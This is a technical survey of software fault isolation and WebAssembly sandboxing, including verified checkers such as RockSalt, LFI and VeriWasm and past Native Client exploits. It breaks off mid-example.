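# Verified WebAssembly and software-fault-isolation runtimes for running untrusted code

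## How can one program run another's code without trusting it?

Software fault isolation (SFI) and WebAssembly (Wasm) are two related ways for a program, called the host, to run untrusted code, called the guest, inside its own process. A web browser hosts font and image libraries written by outsiders, and a cloud server may host code from thousands of customers at once. Without a barrier, a buggy or malicious guest could overwrite the host's data or read its secrets. SFI creates the barrier by restricting or rewriting the guest's machine instructions so that they can access only one region of memory. Wasm is a portable bytecode whose programs can access only their own memory and the functions the host gives them.

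A single missing check can let untrusted code escape its sandbox, so researchers have tried to prove sandboxes correct as well as test them.

### What a process boundary costs

Operating systems usually isolate programs by running each in its own process, with its own address space. The processor's memory hardware blocks any access outside that space. Untrusted code in a separate process runs its ordinary instructions at full speed, but calls between processes are slow. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) lists the minimum steps in such a call: entering the operating system's kernel, copying each argument, saving and restoring registers, switching address spaces and leaving the kernel. The return repeats these steps. The paper estimates that the whole process takes two to three orders of magnitude longer than an ordinary procedure call. Switching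 between virtual machines is slower still, because it means switching between two whole operating systems (Tan, 2017, *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation*).

Even on faster hardware, crossing between hardware-isolated programs is still much slower than crossing between software sandboxes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations and Opportunities of Modern Hardware Isolation Mechanisms*, cite 771 processor cycles for a highly optimised crossing on Intel chips, while some network software spends fewer than a hundred cycles on an entire request. Yedidia (2024), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, timed two isolated programs passing a single byte back and forth on an Apple M1. The exchange took 1,504 nanoseconds between Linux processes and 46 nanoseconds between two software sandboxes inside one process.

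Call overhead matters little for a guest that computes for a full second between calls. It matters for something like Firefox's JavaScript engine, which Sharma, Balaji and colleagues (2026) separated from the rest of the browser in *Mohabi*. The engine offers 2,250 functions, and the browser calls them from roughly ten times as many places in its code. They decided against running the engine in a separate process because each of those calls would have become a message between processes.

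### Confining reads and writes

SFI reverses the bargain. Crossings become cheap, and the guest's own code runs somewhat slower.

Wahbe and colleagues gave the guest a region of memory in which every address has the same upper bits. Before each store whose destination they could not determine in advance, they inserted instructions that set those bits to the region's value. Tan gives the example of a region from 0x12340000 to 0x1234FFFF, in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits. One inserted instruction clears the upper 16 bits and another sets them to 0x1234. A guest that tries to write to 0x99990008 therefore writes to 0x12340008, where it may well damage its own data but cannot damage the host's.

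Confining only writes and jumps this way slowed benchmark programs by 4% on average on the two machines that Wahbe and colleagues tested. Confining reads as well raised the overhead to 22% in the same work, according to Tan. This increase explains why many later systems did not confine reads.

Lucco and Wahbe, who co-wrote the 1993 paper, soon used the technique with Sharp in *Omniware* to run downloaded code in web pages. Google's *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) let a website run compiled x86 programs in the browser without asking the user's permission. WebAssembly then replaced it. *Gobi* (2019) argues that Wasm already provides SFI's core guarantee, access to a single region only, and so could serve as a general sandbox outside web pages, as it now largely does. *Isolation Without Taxation* (Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues, 2021) describes Firefox compiling third-party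 C libraries through Wasm to confine them, and Fastly and Cloudflare using SFI to run different customers' code side by side. SFI on ordinary machine code has also returned, and LLVM, the framework behind many C and C++ compilers, now documents Yedidia's Lightweight Fault Isolation as a compilation target.

### Linear memory and the 8 GiB reservation

A Wasm program reads and writes a single array of bytes, its linear memory. It uses indices into that array and is never given a real address. The engine, the software that compiles and runs the program, adds each index to the array's starting address. An access past the array's current end must trap, which stops the program with an error.

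A runtime can keep every access inside the array by comparing each index with the array's size. These checks slow programs down by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, according to the documentation for Wasmtime, an engine that runs Wasm outside the browser. For 32-bit indices on a 64-bit machine, simple arithmetic makes the comparison unnecessary.

A Wasm load has two parts to its address. The index $i$ comes from the running program, and the constant offset $o$ is part of the instruction (it might be the position of a field within a record). Both are unsigned 32-bit numbers, so neither exceeds $2^{32}-1$, or 4,294,967,295. The engine adds them in 64-bit arithmetic, where the sum cannot overflow:

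$$i + o \le 2\,(2^{32}-1) = 2^{33}-2 = 8{,}589{,}934{,}590$$

Eight GiB is $2^{33}$ bytes, or 8,589,934,592, so the sum is always at least two bytes short of 8 GiB. But an eight-byte load at the highest possible sum reads bytes 8,589,934,590 to 8,589,934,597, the last six of which are past the 8 GiB mark. The engine therefore needs to reserve 8 GiB plus the width of the access.

Reserving addresses uses almost no physical memory. The engine makes only the program's actual memory accessible, perhaps 64 KiB, and leaves the rest as a guard region, where any access causes a hardware fault. If a guest with 64 KiB of memory loads from index 4,294,967,280 with offset 32, the sum is 4,294,967,312, which is 16 bytes past 4 GiB and inside the guard region. The processor faults and the engine reports a trap, without comparing the index with the memory size.

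Some engines reserve less than the full 8 GiB. *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025), from the SpiderMonkey team, reports that Firefox's engine places a guard of 32 MiB plus 64 KiB after the first 4 GiB. According to a comment in Mozilla's source code, a guard of R bytes covers offsets up to R minus the width of the access. Offsets too large for the guard are rare, and the engine checks them explicitly. Smaller reservations are useful because a 48-bit address space has room for only 32,768 reservations of 8 GiB.

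The argument holds only if the index enters the addition as an unsigned 32-bit number, which a compiler can easily get wrong. The register that holds the index is 64 bits wide, and stray bits in its upper half would invalidate the bound. Reading the index as a signed number would also invalidate it, since the index could then be as low as $-2^{31}$ and point 2 GiB before the start of the array. Wasmtime's *Security* page describes a precaution against this second error: a 2 GB guard region before each linear memory, which correctly compiled code never touches.

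Reserving address space does not work with 64-bit indices, which Firefox and Chrome began to accept in Wasm programs around January 2025. A 64-bit index can name any address in the host, and no reservation is large enough to cover that range, so each access needs an explicit bounds check unless the compiler can show that the check is redundant. SpiderMonkey's machine code for a checked load fetches the memory's size, compares the index with it, and then either jumps to the load or reaches an instruction that traps. Programs become between 10% and more than 100% slower.

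The arithmetic in the bounds check can itself be wrong. Suppose an engine tests whether the index plus the width of the access is at most the memory's size, and a guest asks for eight bytes at index $2^{64}-4$. The 64-bit sum wraps round to 4 and passes the test, so the load starts four bytes before the guest's memory. Mistakes in such checks occur in production engines. WebKit developer ccarley2 (2026) reported in *Fix Memory64 bounds checking and overflow checks in BBQ* that one of the Wasm compilers in WebKit, Safari's engine, had incorrect checks for 64-bit memories and a possible overflow with large offsets.

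### Keeping the guest from jumping past a check

The inserted masking instructions help only if the guest executes them, and a guest may be able to jump past them. Function returns and calls through function pointers compile to indirect jumps, which take their destination from a register or memory at run time. If the masking instructions are at addresses 100 and 104 and the store they protect is at 108, a guest can put any address in the register the store uses for its address, jump directly to 108, and write anywhere. Confining jumps to the guest's own code does not prevent this, because 108 is in that code.

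Wahbe and colleagues solved the problem with dedicated registers. Every protected store takes its address from a register that only the inserted instructions may change, so the address is safe no matter how execution reached the store.

That is not enough on x86 processors, because their instructions vary in length. A jump can land inside an instruction, and the processor will decode whatever bytes it finds there. For example, the five bytes B8 0F 05 00 00 load a harmless constant into a register. If a 64-bit x86 processor starts one byte later, it reads 0F 05, the instruction for a system call, which is a direct request to the operating system. A guest could therefore hide forbidden instructions inside permitted ones and jump to them. McCamant and Morrisett (2005), in *Efficient, Verifiable Binary Sandboxing for a CISC Architecture*, blocked this by padding the code so that no instruction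 crosses a 16-byte boundary and forcing every indirect jump to land on such a boundary. Each check is in the same 16-byte block as the instruction it protects, so no indirect jump can land between them. Native Client adopted the same scheme with 32-byte blocks.

Wasm restricts control flow through the design of its bytecode. No Wasm instruction jumps to an arbitrary computed address. Calls go only to the starts of functions, with a type check, and return addresses sit on a stack that the guest cannot read or write. The compiled machine code still contains indirect jumps, so the compiler must preserve these restrictions.

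### Memory isolation, stated precisely

Memory isolation is the property that the guest never reads or writes memory outside its sandbox, except through host functions. Tan gives a version exact enough to prove things about. Let D be the guest's data region, C its code region, and E a set of outside addresses at which the host's functions begin, with no address belonging to more than one of them. Two conditions must hold throughout every execution:

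- every address that the guest reads or writes lies in D;
- every jump by the guest leads to an address in C or in E.

Under the same assumptions, the guest cannot alter its own code, because C lies outside D, and it cannot run instructions it writes into its data, because no jump leads into D. An access that faults in a guard region is harmless because it neither reads nor writes any data.

Systems that confine only writes satisfy half of the first condition. Sharma and colleagues chose this approach for Firefox because the browser already gives each website its own process, so a compromised JavaScript engine can't read another site's secrets from its process's memory. In a server that holds several customers' data in one process, confining only writes would expose that data to compromised code.

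Machine code compiled from Wasm also uses memory that belongs to the engine. For example, SpiderMonkey's checked load fetches the size of the array from this memory. Proving a theorem about such code therefore requires specifying these extra accesses and showing that the guest cannot redirect them.

### Four places where a proof can attach

A sandbox is made up of several pieces of software, and a proof normally covers one of them. The trusted computing base is everything outside the proof that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, and it always includes the processor.

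The proofs use a few common tools. A proof assistant, such as Coq (now Rocq), Isabelle, F* or Lean, mechanically checks every step of a mathematical proof. An SMT solver automatically determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula about bits and numbers. A researcher can prove a rule by having the solver look for values that break it. If the solver establishes that none exist, the rule is proved. An ISA model formally describes what each processor instruction does. A proof about machine code is guaranteed to apply to a real processor only if the model is accurate, and McCamant and Morrisett acknowledge that an error in their model could hide a flaw in their sandbox.

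A binary checker inspects the guest's finished machine code and accepts it only if it obeys the sandbox rules. The checker should be proved sound, meaning that any code it accepts has memory isolation, though it may also reject harmless programs. A checker can be much smaller than a compiler. Yedidia puts LLVM at over two million lines of code and Cranelift, the smaller compiler used in Wasmtime, at 200,000, while Yee and colleagues wrote Native Client's checker in fewer than 600 C statements. Even so, in a contest that Google ran in 2009, Mark Dowd found that this checker accepted certain prefixes before jump instructions, which would have let an attacker run arbitrary code. A soundness proof removes the compiler and the checker's logic from the trusted computing base. The base still includes the ISA model, the proof assistant, the loader that places the accepted bytes in memory, and the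 runtime, which is the host's supporting code around the guest.

A proof about the **compiler** shows that every program it produces stays in its sandbox, whatever the source program, so no later check is necessary. The trusted computing base still includes the formal definitions of the source and target languages, any assembler or linker that runs after the proved part, the proof assistant, and the runtime. The proof may also stop short of the final machine code. Tan describes work from 2014 in which Kroll and others proved in Coq that an SFI rewriting step was correct on an intermediate language of CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. It remained unclear how to combine the two proofs into one about the final machine code.

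A production compiler contains many lowering rules, each of which turns an operation in its intermediate language into machine instructions. An SMT solver can check these rules one at a time. Suppose a rule takes code that shifts a 32-bit index left by three places and then widens it to 64 bits, and reverses the order so that the processor can do the shift as part of the load. A solver might find that the two versions disagree when the index is 4,294,967,295. The original order gives a result below 4 GiB, but the new order gives 34,359,738,360, which is almost 32 GiB and far beyond an 8 GiB reservation. An error like this, where the machine code means something different from the source program, is a miscompilation. Proving single rules correct is useful for compilers too large to verify whole, but it still requires trusting the unchecked rules, the rest of the compiler, the descriptions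 of each operation that people wrote for the solver, the solver itself and the runtime.

**The runtime and its host functions.** Host functions run outside the sandbox with the host's full powers, so even perfect confinement of the guest's own instructions does not protect them. A function that writes a guest's data to a file, such as those in the standard interface WASI, receives an index and a length. It must check that the whole range lies in linear memory and that this guest may use this file. A proof about the runtime can cover these checks and the setup of memory and guard regions. The proof relies on something else to confine the guest's machine code and on the operating system to follow its specification.

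The runtime is also responsible for transitions between host and guest code. By convention, a compiled function restores certain registers before it returns. Kolosick and colleagues give the example of a browser that keeps the address of its screen buffer in one of these registers, r12, while it calls a sandboxed font library. A compromised library can return with a different address in r12. The browser then copies the library's output to that address, so the attacker has written to the browser's memory even though no guest instruction left the sandbox. Transition code saves and restores such registers to prevent this, and mistakes in it have caused vulnerabilities in both Native Client and Wasm systems, including escapes from Native Client's sandbox.

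## Can a small checker guarantee that machine code stays in its sandbox?

A sound binary checker rejects unsafe code before it runs, so the host does not need to know which compiler produced the guest's code, how heavily the compiler optimised it, or whether an attacker wrote the bytes by hand.

McCamant and Morrisett showed how code could escape MiSFIT, an earlier SFI tool for x86 that had no such checker. MiSFIT added masking instructions to a compiler's output and relied on the compiler for proper use of the stack pointer, the register that holds the address of the top of the stack. Their short C program requests 16 more bytes of stack in a loop until the stack pointer reaches an address of the attacker's choice. It then calls a function, and the call pushes its arguments there, which writes the attacker's value outside the sandbox. The compiler worked correctly, but C compilers do not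 guarantee the stack-pointer behavior that MiSFIT relied on.

They divided the work as Java does. The supplier compiles and rewrites the code with any tools, and the user's machine runs a small, separate checker. A third party could instead compile and sign the code, but everyone would have to trust that party, and signing requires a system for distributing keys.

### Native Client's rules for x86

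Native Client gets much of its isolation from the hardware. A 32-bit x86 processor has segment registers that each confine one kind of memory access to a range of addresses. Yee and colleagues set them so that the guest's reads and writes stay in a 256 MB region and its jumps stay in the code at the start of that region. The processor enforces these limits on every access, so ordinary loads and stores need no masking. The checker must ensure that the guest cannot change the segment registers, override them, or execute instructions the checker never examined.

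Four rules do most of this work:

- Reading from the first byte, one instruction after another, the checker finds only permitted instructions. System calls, changes to segment registers and the ordinary return instruction are forbidden.
- No instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary, so every multiple of 32 is the start of an instruction.
- A computed jump takes its destination from a register. The instruction just before it, in the same 32-byte block, clears the lowest five bits of that register.
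- A jump to a fixed address lands on an instruction that the checker found, and never on the second half of a mask-and-jump pair.

Clearing the lowest five bits rounds an address down to a multiple of 32. A guest that tries to jump to 0x00010047 lands at 0x00010040, where the second rule guarantees there is an instruction that the checker has checked. The loader also makes the code unwritable, so the guest cannot alter it after the check.

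Native Client bans return instructions to prevent a race, because a return takes its destination from the stack, where another thread could change it between the check and the jump. Its compiler instead generates code that puts the return address in a register, masks it and jumps to it. The compiler places every call at the end of a 32-byte block, so the return address is already a multiple of 32.

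Yee and colleagues proved on paper that these rules confine control flow. The guest can reach an address only by running on from the previous instruction, by a fixed jump or by a masked jump, and the rules prevent all three from reaching an address that the checker did not record as the start of an instruction. But the proof covers pseudocode, not the C program that Google shipped.

### How Google's checker failed

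Yee and colleagues tested that program with random instructions, an exhaustive enumeration of valid ones, and randomly altered executables, but outsiders still found holes. *Kudos for the first validated exploit!* (Chen, 2008) announced the first in December 2008, before the contest. The checker looked for the bytes 83 E2 E0, which mask the register edx, followed by FF D2, which calls the address in edx. It also accepted FF 12 as the second instruction, which calls an address stored in memory at the location edx points to. The mask then aligns that location but not the address stored there, so the guest can jump to any byte of its own code, including the middle of an instruction that hides a system call.

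The fix added one comparison in two places. In the discussion under Chen's announcement, a reader pointed out that the Native Client paper had printed the unsafe memory form as its example of a safe jump. David Sehr, a co-author, confirmed the typographical error.

More than 600 people then entered Google's contest. Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009) reports that the winning team, Mark Dowd and Ben Hawkes, submitted 12 valid issues. *Exploiting Native Client* (Hawkes, 2009) explains the flaw in how the checker handled x86 prefixes, which are bytes that modify the instruction after them. The checker looked for forbidden prefixes before branches with one-byte codes but not before the two-byte form of conditional jumps. With a suitable prefix, such a jump could land anywhere in Native Client's trusted runtime.

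Another of their attacks used the direction flag, a processor setting that determines whether block-copy instructions move up or down through memory. A guest could set the flag and then call the runtime, which did not clear it, so the runtime's memory copies ran backwards and corrupted its data. Hawkes classes this as a flaw in the checker's logic, though the guest's own reads, writes and jumps all stayed within bounds. A proof that they always would could not have caught it. Other bugs were in the browser plugin and the runtime's memory calls, which the checker does not examine.

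Google concluded that none of the entries pointed to a fundamental flaw in the design. That seems fair for the checker's control-flow rules, because both the prefix bug and the earlier memory-call bug occurred when the C program failed to enforce them.

### Early proofs: PittSFIeld and ARMor

McCamant and Morrisett had already produced a machine-checked proof for PittSFIeld, their x86 sandbox with 16-byte blocks. They wrote a simplified checker and an x86 instruction simulator in ACL2, a Lisp-based theorem prover, and proved that any program the simplified checker accepts keeps its writes and jumps within bounds. The work took someone who had never used a proof assistant less than two months.

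PittSFIeld's working checker was a Perl script that read the text output of a standard disassembler, and it was separate from the ACL2 model used in the proof. *RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) reports that the model covered seven instructions and that Kroll and Dean later found several bugs in PittSFIeld's decoder. The proof was good evidence for the sandboxing method, but it did not rule out errors in decoding real x86 bytes.

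Zhao, Li and colleagues (2011), in *ARMor*, dispensed with a trusted checker. Their system rewrites a program for a small ARM processor and then has HOL, a proof assistant, automatically construct a proof about that particular program. For every instruction $i$ at address $l$, the theorem states

$$\text{writes}(i) \subseteq \text{mem} \quad\text{and}\quad l' \in \text{succ}(l)$$

where mem is the set of addresses that the program may write, $l'$ is the address of the next instruction executed, and succ($l$) is the set of permitted successors. Reads are unrestricted. A mistake by the compiler or the rewriting tool either makes the proof fail or does no harm. The trusted computing base shrinks to the policy, the program logic, an existing formal model of ARM instructions, and HOL.

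The policy needs some care because a binary-rewriting tool supplies the list of permitted successors, and if the list allows too many, the theorem still holds but guarantees less. Proof time was a larger obstacle. ARMor's proof for a 300-instruction program took about 2.5 hours, according to Morrisett and colleagues, whose own checker processes about a million instructions a second. A browser can't wait hours to load a web page, so it needs a checker that has been proved sound once for all programs.

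### RockSalt: a checker generated from patterns

Morrisett helped judge Google's contest, according to Google's *Security Contest Archive*. Three years later, he and his colleagues published RockSalt, a replacement for Native Client's 32-bit checker that they proved sound in Coq.

The proof needed a model of the instruction set, and none existed for the part of x86 that Native Client used, so the researchers built one in Coq. Its decoder turns bytes into instructions, using patterns transcribed from Intel's manual. A translator then turns each instruction into a sequence of simpler operations, and an interpreter defines how each operation changes the machine's registers and memory. The model decodes over 130 instructions and defines the effects of more than 70.

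Morrisett and colleagues found an error in the decoder as soon as they tried to prove that no sequence of bytes decodes to two different instructions. The proof failed because they had flipped one bit in an uncommon form of the MOV instruction. Their tests with compiled C programs had missed the error because compilers rarely produce that form.

The checker uses three patterns, written as regular expressions over bits. One describes permitted instructions that do not affect control flow, one describes jumps and calls to fixed addresses, and one describes a mask followed immediately by a jump or call through the same register. It rejects the code if any bytes match none of these patterns.

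This approach avoids the bug that Chen announced because RockSalt's pattern for masked calls requires the second byte to start with the bits 11, which mean that the destination is in a register. In the safe call FF D2, the second byte is 11 010 010 in binary. The middle three bits mean "call", and the last three select edx. In the unsafe FF 12, the second byte is 00 010 010, so it doesn't match the pattern.

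A program written in Coq turns each pattern into a table. The first state is the whole pattern. For each of the 256 possible next bytes, the program works out what pattern the remaining bytes would have to match, and each new pattern becomes another state. After the byte 83, for example, the masked-jump pattern requires a byte that selects a register. Each choice of register leads to a different state, so the table can require the later jump to use the same register. The process ends when no new patterns appear, and the largest table has 61 states. Morrisett and colleagues proved that a table accepts exactly what its pattern describes.

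At each position, a short driver tries the tables for masked jumps, ordinary instructions, and fixed jumps, in that order. It marks the position as a valid place to land, records the destination of any fixed jump, and moves past the bytes that matched. At the end it checks that every recorded destination and every multiple of 32 is marked.

Suppose a mask-and-call pair starts at address 29. The mask occupies bytes 29 to 31 and the call occupies bytes 32 and 33. The driver matches the five bytes as a unit and marks only address 29. Address 32 remains unmarked, so the final check fails. The checker must reject this code because another masked jump could land on 32 and execute the call without its mask.

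### The theorem and the hand-written C

Morrisett and colleagues call a machine state locally safe if the segment registers still hold their original limits, the code hasn't changed since the checker read it, and the next instruction to execute is at a marked position. They proved that from any locally safe state, the guest returns to a locally safe state within two instructions, and that the segment registers and the code remain unchanged throughout. Applying this result repeatedly shows that the program can never leave the sandbox.

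The proof treats each pattern separately. An ordinary instruction does not change the segment registers, writes only to the data segments and moves on to the next instruction. A fixed jump lands on a marked address because the driver checked its destination. A masked jump takes two steps, and the first leaves the register holding a multiple of 32, an address the driver has also checked.

RockSalt's checker is about 80 lines of Coq, which Morrisett and colleagues translated by hand into just under 100 lines of C. Google's checker had about 600 statements, although some identified the processor or handled floating-point instructions, which RockSalt does not support. On a generated C program of about 200,000 lines, RockSalt took 0.24 seconds and Google's checker took 0.90. Their running times did not differ measurably on small programs.

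The theorem covers the Coq version, so the C translation is part of the trusted computing base. Coq could have generated OCaml code automatically, but then the OCaml compiler and runtime would have had to be trusted. To test the C version, Morrisett and colleagues ran it beside Google's checker on hand-written unsafe programs, a set of benchmarks and more than two thousand randomly generated C programs, and the two agreed on all of them. Most of the detail is in the generated tables, so the hand translation leaves relatively little room for error. But the C compiler can still introduce errors. Zhao and colleagues recount that a routine cleanup of Native Client's C code once allowed a compiler to silently delete a crucial safety check.

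RockSalt was also not ready to replace Google's checker in the browser. Besides floating point, its x86 model lacked vector instructions, interrupts and multiple processors. Real web programs use many of these, and RockSalt would reject any program that contained an unsupported instruction.

### Seven bugs in the x86 model

Morrisett and colleagues tested RockSalt's x86 model against real processors, comparing more than 10 million executed instructions in about 60 hours, but some errors remained. *SpaceSearch* (Weitz, Lyubomirsky and colleagues, 2017) presents SaltShaker, a tool that compares the model with an independent description of x86 from STOKE, a program that optimises machine code. For a given instruction with given operands, SaltShaker uses an SMT solver to search all possible machine states for any in which the two descriptions disagree, whereas each test checks only one state.

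SaltShaker found seven bugs in RockSalt's model and one in STOKE's across 15,255 such instructions. The developers fixed them, and a second run confirmed in under two hours that the two models agreed on all 15,255.

The Coq proof was logically valid, but the processor model it relied on differed from real x86 processors in at least seven ways. How much each bug in the model matters for isolation depends on what the proof uses. For most instructions, it uses only a few facts, such as that they leave the segment registers alone and write only to the data segments. A wrong arithmetic flag would therefore leave the guarantee intact, whereas a missing write to memory could invalidate it. The seven bugs are not evidence that code can escape the sandbox, but they do show that ten million tests were too few to validate the model. Agreement with STOKE's description of x86 is stronger evidence that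 the model is correct, though the two could still share an error.

Correcting a model can also mean repairing the proof that depends on it. The definitions of the model and checker run to about 5,000 lines of Coq, and the proofs to another 10,000. According to the README of RockSalt's public repository, the GoNative project's *CPUmodels*, later changes to the file that defines the instructions' effects broke the soundness proof, and the repair is still on the to-do list. The 2012 theorem therefore applies only to the old model.

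### Lightweight Fault Isolation on ARM64

Much of RockSalt's difficulty comes from the design of x86 processors, whose instructions can be up to 15 bytes long and start at any byte. On ARM64, the 64-bit ARM architecture now common in phones, laptops and servers, every instruction is four bytes long and starts at a multiple of four. A jump on ARM64 therefore cannot land inside an instruction, so the checker needs no blocks or padding.

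Yedidia designed Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) around this regularity. Each guest has a 4 GiB region that starts at a multiple of 4 GiB, so every address in it has the same upper 32 bits. LFI reserves two registers to enforce the boundary. Register x21 always holds the start of the region, and x18 holds an address for the guest to use. LFI reserves three more registers only to make the code faster. The stack pointer and x30, which holds return addresses, must also stay within the sandbox.

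The checker makes one pass over the code, comparing each instruction against a list of allowed ones. No allowed instruction changes x21. The guest can set x18 only with one type of addition, which combines the upper half of x21 with the lower half of another register. Loads, stores and computed jumps must use a protected register or an addressing mode that performs the same combination as part of the access. Code and data share the region, but the operating system's page permissions keep the guest from writing to its code or executing its data.

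The core of Yedidia's checker was 300 lines of Rust, not counting the disassembler, the code that read the executable file, or the list of instruction definitions. The checker processed about 34 MB of code per second on a laptop.

### One sequence accepted and one rejected

Suppose a guest wants to load a value from the address in register x5. The compiler would normally produce a single instruction:

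    ldur x2, [x5]

The checker rejects it, because x5 is an ordinary register and could hold any address in the host. LFI's rewriting tool replaces it with two instructions, both of which the checker accepts:

    add  x18, x21, w5, uxtw
    ldur x2, [x18]

Here w5 is the lower half of x5, and uxtw extends it to 64 bits with zeros before the addition. If the sandbox starts at 0x0000000700000000 and x5 holds the host address 0x00007FFF12345678, the addition puts 0x0000000712345678 in x18, and the load then reads the guest's own memory. If x5 already holds an address in the sandbox, the addition copies it unchanged, so a correct program behaves as before.

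Jumping straight to the second instruction does not help an attacker, because x18 is a dedicated register like those of Wahbe and colleagues. The checker can therefore examine the two instructions separately and accepts them in any order, whereas RockSalt's driver must keep each mask and jump together.

As in Wasm engines, a guard region stops any load that starts at the sandbox's last byte and runs past the end.

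### The automated proof of 2025

A list of allowed instructions is easy to get wrong. In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) report that earlier versions of LFI had soundness bugs because some allowed instructions could modify registers in ways the designers had not realised. They set out to check every instruction on the list automatically.

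First they simplified LFI so that its checker could accept or reject each instruction on its own. The 2024 design had sometimes let the guest move the stack pointer without protection if a memory access followed soon afterwards. Removing this exception reduced speed only slightly.

The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds before and after every instruction. In the version of LFI with the widest guard regions, it has four parts:

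- x21 holds the start of the sandbox and never changes;
- x18 and the stack pointer are in the sandbox or less than about 128 MiB outside it;
- the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, is in the sandbox;
- x30 holds an address in the sandbox or one of three entry points to the runtime.

Writing this down took about 20 lines in the solver's input language, and it was the only manual step. Call the invariant $I$. For every allowed instruction $c$ and every machine state $s$, the proof must establish

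$$I(s) \Rightarrow \text{Confined}(s,c) \wedge \bigl(\text{Stops}(s,c) \vee I(\text{next}(s,c))\bigr)$$

Confined means that no access outside the sandbox succeeds, and Stops means that the guest faults or hands control to the runtime. If this holds for each instruction on its own, and the guest starts in a state that satisfies $I$, then no sequence of allowed instructions can escape the sandbox.

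Sotoudeh and Yedidia took the effects of each instruction from Arm's formal specification of the architecture. The tool ASLP extracted the part that applies to a given instruction, and their Python program translated it into logical formulas. The SMT solver Yices2 then searched for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which running the instruction would escape the sandbox or break the invariant. If there is no such state, the instruction passes.

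The solver finds no counterexample for the addition into x18, because the lower half of a register is always between 0 and $2^{32}-1$, so the sum stays within 4 GiB of x21. It would immediately find one for the rejected load through x5, because the invariant does not limit x5.

The stack pointer shows why the invariant allows some slack. ARM64 has an instruction that reads from the address in the stack pointer and then lowers the pointer by, say, eight bytes. If the pointer is at the very start of the sandbox, the read succeeds and the pointer ends up eight bytes outside, which the invariant permits. Running the instruction again would read from the guard region and fault, stopping the guest, so a loop cannot move the pointer any further. A plain subtraction reads nothing and so does not fault, which means a loop could keep lowering the pointer. Such a loop defeated MiSFIT. Here, the query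 about the subtraction instruction alone would fail, because the solver would find a state in which the pointer is already at the limit and the subtraction takes it beyond.

ARM64 has only $2^{32}$ possible instruction encodings, about 4.3 billion, so Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran LFI's checker on all of them and sent every accepted one to the solver. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of two versions of LFI, the second of which packs sandboxes more tightly. They found no bugs in the checker, but they found gaps in LFI's written specification, including missing details about the memory around the first and last sandboxes.

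This procedure has an advantage over RockSalt's because its proof applies to the instructions that the working checker actually accepts. If an error in the disassembler had added a dangerous instruction to the list, it would have been noticed. Nobody has to translate the program that runs into the program in the theorem by hand.

### What the LFI proof assumes

In exchange, readers must trust more of the proof machinery. Coq checked RockSalt's entire argument, from single bytes to whole programs. The LFI result depends on Yices2, ASLP and the new Python program, and a short written argument extends it from single instructions to whole programs. Arm's specification is a better starting point than a model transcribed from a manual, but Sotoudeh and Yedidia had to edit it. They removed code for atomic instructions, which coordinate access to shared memory, because ASLP could not process it.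 They justify this removal by noting that the proof does not concern race conditions. They also replaced the functions that describe certain traps.

They were more cautious about when the processor faults. A write can straddle the boundary between unmapped memory and the host's memory. This would be harmless if the processor always faulted before writing any bytes, but as far as they know, ARM does not always guarantee that order. They therefore required every instruction to be safe even if faults always come after its other effects.

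The proof also assumes that the runtime is correct. The runtime must leave a 4 GiB guard region unmapped on each side of the sandbox and make the sandbox's first 4 KiB read-only, because those 4 KiB hold the addresses of the runtime's functions. If the runtime mistakenly maps host data into a guard region, a guest can read that data using instructions that the checker correctly accepts.

LFI has changed since the proof. In LLVM's documentation, x27 holds the start of the sandbox and x28 the protected address, in place of x21 and x18. Accounting for the renamed registers requires only small edits to the invariant and rerunning the proof. The new design also reserves x25 to point to a small area of per-thread runtime data, which the guest reads and writes through that register. The 2025 invariant has no condition on x25, so a proof of the current design would need to add one.

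Sotoudeh and Yedidia expect their method to work for RISC-V, which also has regular instructions. LFI for 64-bit x86 is harder to handle because its checker has to recognise certain sequences of instructions as units, much as Native Client's did, and there are far too many of these to test one by one. A proof would have to cover whole families of instructions in a single query, leaving their constants as unknowns for the solver.

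## Can the output of a WebAssembly compiler be checked after compilation?

Native Client and LFI require compilers to produce code in a form that a small checker can recognise, but Wasm compilers follow no such rule. They insert safety checks early and optimise afterwards, so in the machine code a check may be far from the memory access it protects. The optimiser may even delete a check because an earlier one covers the same index.

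Optimisers sometimes move a load ahead of the check that makes it safe. *Building a safety verifier for Wasm*, a set of slides by Johnson, Thien and colleagues from October 2020, gives the example of a loop that contains a switch statement. The compiled code compares the case number with the size of a table of jump destinations, then loads a destination from the table. The case number stays the same throughout the loop, so the optimiser moved the load in front of the loop to avoid repeating it, but left the comparison inside. The load then ran before the case number was checked, so a guest could choose a number that made the load read memory outside the table. Lucet, a Wasm compiler built on Cranelift, had a bug of this kind in 2019.

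A checker for optimised code has to work out what each register can hold at each point in the program. *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* ("trust, but verify"; Johnson, Thien and colleagues, 2021) presents such a checker, VeriWasm, for the x86-64 output of the WebAssembly compiler Lucet. Fastly used Lucet to compile its customers' programs, and Mozilla used it for two third-party libraries in Firefox.

### Finding the instructions

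VeriWasm starts with the functions in the binary's symbol table and decodes their instructions using Yaxpeax, an existing disassembler. It builds a control-flow graph for each function, which records the blocks of instructions that can run after each block. It rejects the binary if it finds an instruction that Lucet doesn't use, such as a system call.

Computed jumps are the main difficulty, because in arbitrary machine code it may be impossible to determine where they lead. In Wasm, only the jump table needs one, and Lucet compiles jump tables in a predictable way:

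    cmp rax, 7
    jae default_case
    mov rdx, 0x4000
    mov rbx, [rdx + rax*4]
    add rdx, rbx
    jmp rdx

The first two lines send every index of 7 or more to the default case, so the final jump can use only the first seven entries of the table at 0x4000. VeriWasm reads those entries and disassembles the code they lead to. That code may contain more jump tables, so VeriWasm repeats the process until it finds no new jumps. It rejects any computed jump that does not fit the pattern. It also rejects the faulty loop from the slides, because the table load comes before the comparison.

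### Following an index through the registers

VeriWasm then analyses each function by abstract interpretation, which steps through the code with descriptions of values instead of actual values. The analysis of linear memory needs only three descriptions: the start of linear memory, a number below $2^{32}$, and unknown. By Lucet's convention, register rdi holds the start of linear memory when a function begins, and everything else starts as unknown.

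Johnson and colleagues illustrate the analysis with a function like this:

    foo:
        mov  eax, eax
        mov  rsi, [rdi + rax + 0x48]
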